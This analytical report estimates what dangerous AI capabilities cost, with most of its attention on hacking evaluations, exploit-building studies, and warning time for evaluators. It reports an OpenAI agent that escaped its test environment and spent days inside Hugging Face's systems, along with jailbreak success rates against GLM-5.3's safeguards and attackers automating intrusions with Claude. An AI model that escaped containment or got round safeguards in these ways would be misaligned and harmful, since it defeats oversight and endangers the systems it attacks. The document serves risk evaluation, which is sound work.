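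In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out less than three months earlier. Most of the drop had happened by the end of September, when Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for Astra, with scores one point apart.

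Most of this difference comes from the list price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's original prices. Its cached input costs a tenth as much as Astra's, which could account for the rest even if Sol used no fewer tokens.

The comparison also starts from a model that was expensive for its score. When Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that it scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index in use at the time. Astra used fewer tokens, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so Astra cost more to run. Because Sol reached the same score on that index for less money, the 15% overstates how much the cost at a fixed score fell.

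On the index that Artificial Analysis used in late September, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored six points lower than Astra. The new mix of tasks also changed the cost figures. Astra's list price was the same, but its cost per task rose from $1.67 on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page, to $3.26 on the newer one.

### Contamination

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can reach a given score without the ability the score is meant to measure. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new science questions but has memorised the answers to 40% of those in the test. It gets that 40% right plus 60% of the rest, for a total of 76%. A small, cheap model could reach a threshold of 75% this way, and the capability would appear to have become cheaper even though the model lacked it.

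Public benchmarks are most exposed to this problem. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. Contamination could also have affected the costs in *Razavi-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly 90% of the rise in the top score came before the full reference answers became public on 30 June 2026, so training on those answers can't explain most of it. But the four models that were cheapest in November all came out after that date, so training on the answers could have helped some of them, although Zhang and colleagues present no evidence that it did.

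Zhu measured how much suspect benchmarks affect a price index. The capability scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of these for signs of contamination by checking whether models from some years score better than their general capability predicts. Six showed this pattern, but that doesn't prove contamination, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

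Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998. But the estimated fall in price became smaller under each of the three ways that Zhu dealt with uncertainty in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | Annual fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |
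| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

Only the last of the three results without the six benchmarks is clearly different from zero. The change in the first row could also be due to chance.

A price index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on how far apart the models are. Zhu's index subtracts the value of the capability gain from the change in average price:

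change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − (price per unit of capability × gain in capability)

All the terms are in logarithms. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the average price rose by 0.07 a year and the gain in capability was worth 0.96, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.89. Without the six benchmarks, the models gained about as much capability, but the price per unit of capability was half as high, so the gain was worth 0.46 and the quality-adjusted price fell by about 0.38. An evaluator who checked only whether the models stayed in the same order would have missed this difference.

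### Long agent tasks

These estimates are weak evidence about long agent tasks. The 13-fold figure comes from mathematics, science and games. *Razavi-Bench* has short questions that a model answers without tools. SWE-bench Verified is the only agent benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' study, and the main estimate for it rests on 13 data points, with an interval from a 32-fold annual fall to a rise of nearly 50%. The team also lacked historical prices for cached input, which can make up much of an agent's bill, so they used current prices for earlier dates.

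The cost of long tasks can fall at a different rate because an agent may need a minimum level of reliability at every step. If errors are independent and the agent can't correct them, a model that gets 98% of steps right would finish a 10-step task 82% of the time but a 200-step task only 2% of the time. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would finish the 200-step task 82% of the time. If both cost the same per step, the less reliable model would cost nearly 50 times as much per success on the 200-step task, even though the two would score almost the same on single questions. Using the 13-fold rate to estimate how long an attack will stay expensive assumes that the rate also holds for long tasks.

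## What has been measured of the cost of dangerous capabilities?

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) proposes judging AI's effect on hacking by what each stage of an attack costs. It argues that attackers used to need money or rare skills for some stages. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, could take experts months. In the paper's view, the main danger of AI is a collapse in these costs.

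Their method borrows from inflation statistics, which follow the price of a fixed basket of goods. The team chose seven typical attacks as the basket, drawing on over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had recorded. For each stage of an attack, they asked how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They wrote 50 challenges to test models on different stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from that period, solved 12 of the 50 and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs. The team concluded that it could neither carry out a full attack nor help much with a serious one.

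A success rate is not yet a price, though. To fill in the basket, an evaluator also needs the cost of the model's work at each stage and the cost of the human work it replaces. This invented attack shows why every stage matters:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying targets | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Building the means of entry | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| Getting in unnoticed | $20,000 | $20,000 |
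| Turning access into money | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $40,000 |

The second stage becomes 30 times cheaper, but the whole attack becomes only 2.5 times cheaper. Even if the model did that stage for free, the attack would still cost $38,000. Most figures published in 2026 are prices for a single stage.

### Simulated attacks

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. No model completed it with under 30 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of an attempt at model developers' advertised prices.

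| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $1.19 |

Thirty million tokens cost about $26 at Opus's rate. An expert's 20 hours of work would cost $3,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

But $85 is the price of one attempt, whether or not it completes the attack. GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11, and DeepSeek didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI generally gave each model ten runs. If all ten fail, the true success rate is below 26% with 95% confidence, so a success costs at least about $180 with GLM-5.2 and at least about $4.60 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's lower bound is so small because ten runs cost only $12 in total. An evaluator could run DeepSeek about 700 times for the price of ten Opus runs. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets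 past the step where it usually stops. AISI can't tell from the runs whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long task.

A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since finished the range. According to the blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, AISI and CAISI reported in July that it completed the attack in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. If a run cost $50 (an invented figure), a completed attack would cost $500, but with one success in ten runs, the 95% interval for this cost is about $110 to $20,000.

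On shorter hacking tasks, AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. DeepSeek was 45 times cheaper per solved task, compared with 71 times cheaper per token on the range, which suggests it used more tokens to do the same work. Tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, so the saving on harder tasks may be smaller.

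These prices are for attacking an unguarded network, because the ranges have no defenders watching and setting off an alert carries no penalty for the agent.

### Offence and defence with the same money

Cheap models also help the people protecting a network. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on offence and defence at fixed spending. It used 39 capture-the-flag challenges for offence and, for defence, 31 questions about two recorded incidents, which an agent answers by searching a fictional company's logs. Each model attempted each item three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt.

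The table shows some of the offensive results. The last column divides total spending by the number of successful attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Refused attempts (of 117) | Published cost per solve | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
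| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | none | none |

The published costs per solved challenge appear to be three times too high. Each is the cost of a full run divided by the number of challenges solved in an average round of 39 attempts, but the full run seems to include three rounds, or 117 attempts. If Opus's total of $94.58 covered only 39 attempts, they would have cost an average of $2.43 each, which is above the cap per attempt. The error doesn't change the order of the models.

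GPT-5.6 Sol appears to need the fewest tokens for hacking of any model in the table because it refused nine attempts in ten, and a refusal uses almost no tokens. After OpenAI verified the account of Kassianik and colleagues, Sol's success rate rose to 87.2%, though they warn that other things may have changed between the two runs. Still, the result suggests that the main difficulty for someone misusing a closed model may be getting past the provider's checks, which tokens per success doesn't measure.

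The team concludes that extra spending improves offence much more than defence. To test this, they checked how much of each score the models had earned by the time an attempt had cost $0.80.

| Model | Offence, at $0.80 | Offence, full budget | Defence, at $0.80 | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
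| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence. Opus gained more on offence, but it already had 91% of the defensive points at $0.80, so it had little room to improve on defence. Only DeepSeek had plenty of room to improve on defence and barely did. Doubling its cap to $4.20 raised its defensive score by 0.9 points.

The defensive test is also old and public. Given only the questions and not the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 55%, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. Spending more can't improve a memorized answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that cheaper AI favours attackers.

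### Flaws in real software

Benchmarks contain flaws that somebody planted or already knows about. In April 2026, Anthropic published the cost of a search for unknown flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Mythos Preview examined OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

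The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who wanted to find this flaw would have had to budget for the whole search.

The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, they cost at most $500 each on average, but this was the most serious one. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several flaws, and Carlini and colleagues think the one they describe in detail would be hard to use in an attack.

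These totals don't give a reliable cost per success for the next search. The scaffold directed each run to a different file, so the 1,000 runs were not 1,000 tries at the same task. Repeated searches might find the OpenBSD flaw almost every time, or hardly ever. The totals also leave out human work. Software can cheaply confirm that a program has crashed, but Anthropic pays outside experts to check reports before sending them to developers. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports.

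An attacker can avoid much of the search for a flaw by waiting for the developer to publish a fix, which shows where the flaw was. Users who haven't installed the fix remain exposed. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview the fixes for 21 Windows flaws, with three runs for each. The model built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for eight of them, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit.

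Each of these exploits gives full control of a computer to someone who can already run programs on it, so an attacker would first need another way in. Xiao and colleagues conclude that building one now takes only a few thousand dollars and access to the model. But access was a barrier, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, built no complete Windows exploit even with its safeguards switched off.

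By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation.

| Work | Spending on the model | Result | Spending per success |
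|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, search of OpenBSD | under $20,000 | One serious flaw, several dozen other findings | under $20,000 for the serious flaw |
| Mythos Preview, Windows fixes | $15,700 | Eight exploits | about $2,000 |
| GLM-5.3, Firefox | over $100,000 | Six versions compromised | over $16,700 |
| GLM-5.3, Firefox, once set up | about $6,000 | The same six versions | about $1,000 |
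| GLM-5.3, Chrome | about $100,000 | No success | no finite figure |

The two Firefox rows differ because Ament and colleagues spent most of their money on preliminary tests and on building a realistic test environment. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay at least part of that, plus wages. Someone who obtained a finished setup would pay closer to $1,000.

That price may not last. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, so the next attack would need a different flaw in its place.

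The Chrome result gives only a rough lower limit on the cost of a success. If the whole $100,000 had been spent on independent attempts of the same kind, that limit would be about $33,000, with 95% confidence. Some of the money probably went on setup, which lowers the limit. Ament and colleagues also say that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

### The lag of open-weight models

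Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models anyone can download trail closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months. This is based on an index of hacking benchmarks on which GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI considers GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

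Anthropic's account makes the gap look smaller. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview have arrived five months after Mythos Preview was announced. But if GLM-5.3, which came out in August, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, it matched those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

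Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different skills. According to figures from its developer, Z.ai, reported by lucavauda, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8. On a test of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, while Mythos 5 scored in the mid-seventies. A single estimate of the gap in months averages over both skills, even though the gap has closed only for the first.

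The lag matters for cost because a closed model's provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. At 64%, an attacker needs 1.6 tries on average, so the safeguards add little to the cost. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. However, Ament and colleagues also met no refusals in their Firefox work, which they had described to the model as a security exercise.

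### Does cheap model work mean cheap attacks?

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences, but anyone able to mount an expert attack has had more valuable targets. If models do the work that used to need an expert, such companies could become targets too. Irregular adds that this can happen even if a model doesn't carry out the whole attack, as long as it speeds up the stages where attackers used to get stuck.

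A simple model from 2025 by Carlini and colleagues, which lucavauda describes, makes the same point:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose an attacker earns $20 from each victim. If the exploit costs $20,000, the attack is profitable only with more than 1,000 victims. If it costs $1,000, the attack is profitable with more than 50, so programs with few users become worth attacking.

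The formula leaves out what the attacker spends on each victim. If reaching a victim and collecting the money costs $25, an attack that earns $20 per victim loses money even when the exploit is free. Xiao and colleagues note that after a model has built an exploit, the attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A flaw may also be useless against a particular target because, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes, the target does not use the vulnerable part of the program or the attacker cannot reach that part.

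AI may reduce these other costs too. For instance, Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to help with avoiding detection and considered this a neglected risk. This help is harder to measure because a test would need realistic defenders.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment during an evaluation and spent four and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By lucavauda's account, it took about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the signs but misclassified their severity and did not wake the staff on call. So thousands of failed actions don't always expose an attacker in time. However, OpenAI had turned off the agent's safeguards for the evaluation, and one incident can't show how often other defenders would have reacted sooner.

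Afterwards, OpenAI used three million GPU hours to investigate. Experts valued that GPU time at $4 million to $15 million. lucavauda divides a middle estimate of $7 million by the $20,000 cost of the OpenBSD search to get a ratio of 350 to 1. However, the two events are unrelated, and few victims would investigate on such a scale.

The work of fixing flaws is a better-documented burden on defenders. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about 12%, had been fixed. Some of the reports were recent, but human developers fix flaws more slowly than models find them. Epoch AI also reports that the number of severe flaws published in a month has surged past the earlier record of about 490, although it thinks part of the surge may be due to more people looking.

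An attacker also risks being caught. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a campaign in which a group with reported links to the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of its intrusions into about 30 targets, until Anthropic noticed and blocked it. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider can notice, but the victims and the police still can. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the expected loss from being arrested or from losing a valuable way into a system.

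### Incidents so far

If cyberattacks had become much cheaper for many people, there should be more of them. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the same month as the first poll.

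Two polls three months apart can rule out a sudden wave of attacks on the public, but not a moderate increase. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, the September figure would have to reach about 13% for the difference to be statistically clear. Polls of individuals also miss attacks on companies unless the consequences reach their customers. A theft of data can go unnoticed for months, and GLM-5.3 had been out for only a few weeks by September.

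Published reports of AI use in attacks have increased. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that AI was used, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, rather than just assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of those in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one such case from August, in which researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

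The website counts only incidents that people noticed and wrote up. Security companies now look harder for signs of AI, and most of the incidents have only one independent publisher. But attacks where AI did some of the work rose sixfold, which is more than the rise in reports overall, so more reporting is unlikely to explain all of the increase. The list is also consistent with the polls, because a hundred more attacks in a year, mostly on organisations, would not show up in a survey of the public.

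These counts don't include the attackers' costs. An increase could come from cheaper attacks, more capable models at the same cost, or existing criminals changing their tools.

### Biology

Cost per success is much harder to apply to biology, because checking a result can take weeks of laboratory work. The expected cost per success is (C + V)/p, where C is the cost of an attempt, V is the cost of checking it, and p is the probability that it succeeds. V is close to zero in hacking tests, but it can be nearly the whole cost in a laboratory.

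Suppose it costs $2 to have a model write instructions for a harmless laboratory procedure, and testing them takes three weeks and costs $5,000. If one attempt in ten works and attempts are made one after another, a success takes 30 weeks and costs $50,020 on average. Free tokens would save $20 of that. Ruling out a 1% success rate would take about 300 failed attempts and cost $1.5 million. Both the cost and the delay are lower if a laboratory can test many variants at once.

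The success rate also depends on the person doing the lab work. If the instructions are right half the time and a beginner carries out correct instructions successfully one time in five, then p is 10%. Even if the model's instructions were always right, p would rise only to 20%. A failed test doesn't show whether the instructions were wrong or the beginner made a mistake.

Evaluators can't responsibly run dangerous experiments, so they test models with written questions or harmless substitutes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. CAISI likewise found that it blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models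 do. So the advice is easy to get, but the price per correct answer is weak evidence of what a working result would cost.

An uplift study, which compares people working with and without a model, comes closer to measuring this cost. If 10% of beginners succeeded at the $5,000 procedure without a model and 20% with one, the laboratory cost per success would fall from $50,000 to $25,000. The saving would come from fewer failed tests, so it would hardly depend on the price of tokens. Measuring it would take a large study, because with 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 14 points, too wide to show that the model had helped.

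## Which measure best warns that a dangerous capability has become cheap?

To give useful warning, a measure has to change while most potential attackers still can't afford the capability. The table compares six candidates.

| Measure | Counts retries? | Works for open-weight models? | Has a value before the first success? | Shows who can afford the capability? | Still correct after a price cut? | Cost to measure |
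|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | No | Only if a provider hosts the model | Yes | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Cost per task | No | Yes, using chip rent | Yes | Only who can afford one attempt | After recalculation | A few runs |
| Expected cost per success | Yes | Yes, using chip rent | Only a lower bound | Yes, for people with the same setup | After recalculation | Many runs if success is rare |
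| Cost at a fixed score | If the test allows them | Yes, using chip rent | Not until a model reaches the score | Partly, as a score is not an attack | After recalculation | Runs of every promising model |
| Compute per success | Yes | Yes | Only a lower bound | Only after conversion to money | Yes | Many runs, plus the model's size |
| Score-expenditure curve | If the test allows them | Yes, using tokens or chip rent | Yes | Yes, up to the largest budget tested | Yes, if spending is in tokens | The most runs |

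The choice of measure matters most when success rates change quickly. Suppose an evaluator runs three models, released over one year, on the same simulated attack (all numbers are invented).

| | January model | July model | December model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $10 | $12 |
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $60 | $40 |
| Successes in 100 attempts | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Expected cost per success | Over $1,700 | $6,000 | $200 |

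Between July and December, the token price rose by 20%, but the cost per attempt fell by a third and the cost per successful attack fell 30-fold. Someone who followed only token prices would have thought the attack was getting more expensive.

Expected cost per success is much less informative when successes are rare. With one success in 100 attempts, the July figure could be anywhere from about $1,100 to $240,000. The January figure is only a lower bound, and it would be the same for a model about to succeed as for one that never would.

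A score-expenditure curve can tell those two models apart if the score gives credit for partial progress. If the January model completed 12 of an attack's 32 steps with $50 and 20 steps with $500, the evaluator would know that more spending got it further. But the average score can still look reassuring even after a model can complete the whole attack. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack once despite averaging only about half the steps.

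A price cut makes misuse cheaper, so a measure that doesn't change with prices isn't always better. If evaluators publish token counts next to the dollar figure, as Irregular suggests, and split them into fresh input, cached input and output, anyone can apply new prices without repeating the runs.

For a capability that models have already shown, the best warning is the lowest expected cost per success with any available model, recalculated whenever models or prices change. This is the cost of reaching a fixed score, set at one complete success. Open-weight models need a separate figure because no provider can block their misuse. Before the first success, the score-expenditure curve is the only one of the six measures that can show a model getting closer to success.

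### From cost to warning time

If a success costs C today and the cost falls k-fold a year, it will cost C/k^t after t years. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once C/k^t has fallen to B. Solving for t gives the warning time:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Suppose a success costs $10,000 today and the actor has $100, so the cost has to fall 100-fold. If it falls 5-fold a year (k = 5), that takes 4.61/1.61, or about 2.9 years. At k = 13, the average rate that Roodman and Bye report, it takes 4.61/2.56, or about 1.8 years. At the 1.7-fold rate in Zhu's price index, it would take about 8.7 years.

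An error in C matters less than these disagreements about k. If the true cost is a third of the measured one, perhaps because attackers have a better scaffold, the warning time shrinks by about eight months at k = 5 and five months at k = 13. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success must budget about three times the expected cost, and so has to wait five to eight months longer.

The formula assumes that the cost falls at a constant rate, but the decline seems to slow as a capability ages. The next table compares the constant 13-fold rate with two slowing declines. In the third column, the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, and then stays at 4.7-fold. The last column is an invented case in which the cost falls 13-fold in the first year, and each later year's factor is the square root of the previous year's.

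| Years from now | Constant 13-fold | From 75-fold to 4.7-fold | From 13-fold, halving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $769 | $266 | $769 |
| 2 | $59 | $28 | $213 |
| 3 | $4.55 | $6 | $112 |
| 4 | $0.35 | $1.30 | $82 |
| Reaches $100 after | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |

So a slowing decline can mean either more or less warning. If the cost falls fastest right after a capability first appears, the actor with $100 can afford it sooner than the average rate predicts. In the last column, the same actor has to wait almost twice as long, and one with $50 could never afford it because the cost levels off at about $59.

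The age of the capability matters for the same reason. If a success still costs $10,000 two years after a model first succeeded, and the cost is now falling 4.7-fold a year, the warning time is 3 years rather than 1.4.

The formula also covers only costs that fall with the price of running models. If each attack needs another $80 for expenses such as servers and stolen accounts, the actor with $100 has $20 left for the model. The warning time then rises to 3.9 years at k = 5 and 2.4 years at k = 13. If the other costs exceed $100, cheaper models alone will never make the attack affordable for this actor.

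### How a small evaluation budget uses up the warning

The warning starts only when someone measures the capability and tells the people who can prepare for it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's protections depend on the time between when AI companies disclose a dangerous capability to governments and when malicious or irresponsible people get it.

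Evaluators with small budgets lose part of that time. In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier pointed out that models were gaining from larger budgets while any given level of performance was rapidly getting cheaper. He estimated that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, and argued that without it, large effects that were already close would be hard to foresee.

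The warning-time formula shows how much time is at stake. Suppose an evaluator can afford to discover a capability only once it costs E per success. The remaining warning is ln(E/B)/ln(k). For an actor with $100, it looks like this:

| Cost per success when the evaluator first sees it | Warning left at k = 5 | Warning left at k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| $1,000 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
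| $300 | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| $100 | None | None |

Each tenfold cut in the evaluation budget shortens the warning by 1.4 years at k = 5 and by almost 11 months at k = 13. An evaluator who spends no more than the attacker can get no warning, since both discover the capability at the same time.

Spending more on tests doesn't always give more warning, however. The calculation assumes that a capability is expensive before it becomes cheap, but sometimes a new model succeeds easily where the previous one seemed unable to succeed at all, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest simulated network. If the first model that can carry out an attack does so for $500, an actor with $100 will be able to afford it in one year at k = 5 and in under eight months at k = 13. Spending more to test the older models would not have helped if they couldn't carry out the attack at any price.

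A practical objection is that nobody can afford large-budget tests for every model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring compute costs were squeezing the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models, and that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. But the evaluation budget doesn't have to be unlimited. To warn L years before an actor with budget B can afford a success, an evaluator has to detect successes that cost B × k^L. Spending three times that amount gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For B = $100, the required spending on each type of attack is:

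| Warning wanted | Spending at k = 5 | Spending at k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,500 | $3,900 |
| 2 years | $7,500 | $50,700 |
| 3 years | $37,500 | $659,100 |

At k = 13, one year's warning on 20 types of attack would cost $78,000 per model, and two years' warning would cost about $1 million. Testing several models a year with two years' warning would cost about as much as Cottier expected. Long runs also cost less than their token counts suggest. AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. At the price AISI paid to run Claude Opus on its simulated network, a billion tokens would cost about $850.

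Evaluators can save money by testing in two stages. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans to use cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives". Suppose a company has 12 model versions to test in a year, and a cheap test costs $5,000 and a thorough one $300,000. Testing every version thoroughly would cost $3.6 million. Running cheap tests on all 12 and thorough tests on the three that improved most would cost $960,000. But cheap tests are poor at predicting which new tasks a model will solve, so the company should also run some thorough tests on a fixed schedule, whatever the cheap ones show.

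A shortage of time is harder to fix with money. An evaluator can run a hundred attempts at once, but can't divide one long attempt among a hundred machines if each step depends on the last. Testing can continue after release, because a capability that is expensive on release day may take months to become affordable. With each month of delay, the cost falls another 13% at k = 5 and 19% at k = 13. Late testing of an open-weight model can still help defenders prepare, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

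### Proposals to test and report larger budgets

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wants safety frameworks to take spending into account. In these documents, AI companies set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. In the abstract of his 2026 machine learning conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute, and updating the frameworks to reflect realistic use of large amounts of compute.

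Brown had made a similar argument in February, during a dispute about Google's Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves a model's problem-solving while it runs. Critics objected when Google released a much stronger version without safety results. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google replied that its framework did not require new tests for this version, but that it had run some and would publish them.

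Brown thought the critics were missing the main problem. He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's, and that most frameworks dated from before extra compute made so much difference. He suggested estimating how well a model would do with $1,000 of compute and a very good scaffold. If companies had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, he argued, Deep Think would probably have changed little for safety, apart from giving casual users easier access to good scaffolding.

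The example is less clear than it seemed because Deep Think was running on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than on Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score, and 84.6% with it. The new model accounts for over 80% of the improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Deep Think on this test. Testing the old model with a larger budget might not have predicted that improvement.

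Google's safety results also gave Brown's argument mixed support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model did considerably worse on hacking tests with Deep Think than without it, once inference costs are taken into account. Even with high levels of compute, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. This supports comparing settings at equal cost, as Brown wants, but it also shows that extra compute doesn't always increase a dangerous capability. The card gives no budgets for these results, so "high levels" could mean $100 or $100,000 per task.

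Mowshowitz objected that working out how to spend compute well is a large part of the cost. If a company sells a product that makes spending $1,000 of compute on a question as easy as paying $1,000, it gives attackers something they would otherwise have to build, which reduces their one-off cost F. He concluded that a scaffold clearly better than what outsiders can build needs its own safety tests.

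Brown's $1,000 is far less than the richest attackers could spend. Suppose a state would pay $10 million to attack one important target successfully, and a model solves 20% of similar test tasks at $100 per task and 30% at $1,000. At $10 million per task, it would solve 70% if every tenfold increase keeps adding ten points, but only 30% if the curve has already levelled off. Nobody will run a full set of tests at that budget, so an evaluator has to project from smaller ones. In this example, the evaluator should report a range from 30% to 70% and the largest budget tested.

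Even if such states exist, evaluators should consider price for most known attacks, because rich states could already hire the experts, while the costs that Rodriguez and colleagues describe kept smaller groups out. If a model can do the same work for $10,000, it saves those states money and gives many smaller groups an ability they didn't have. Evaluators should ask only whether a model can carry out an attack at any price when the model can do something no human team can, or when a single success would be catastrophic.

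Cost also affects what a state can do. With $10 million, it could pay for the model's part in 1,000 successes at $10,000 each, or 100,000 at $100 each. An evaluator who reported only that the attack was possible would miss this difference. A score-expenditure curve with a projection covers both kinds of attacker, which is a reason to publish the whole curve rather than one point on it.

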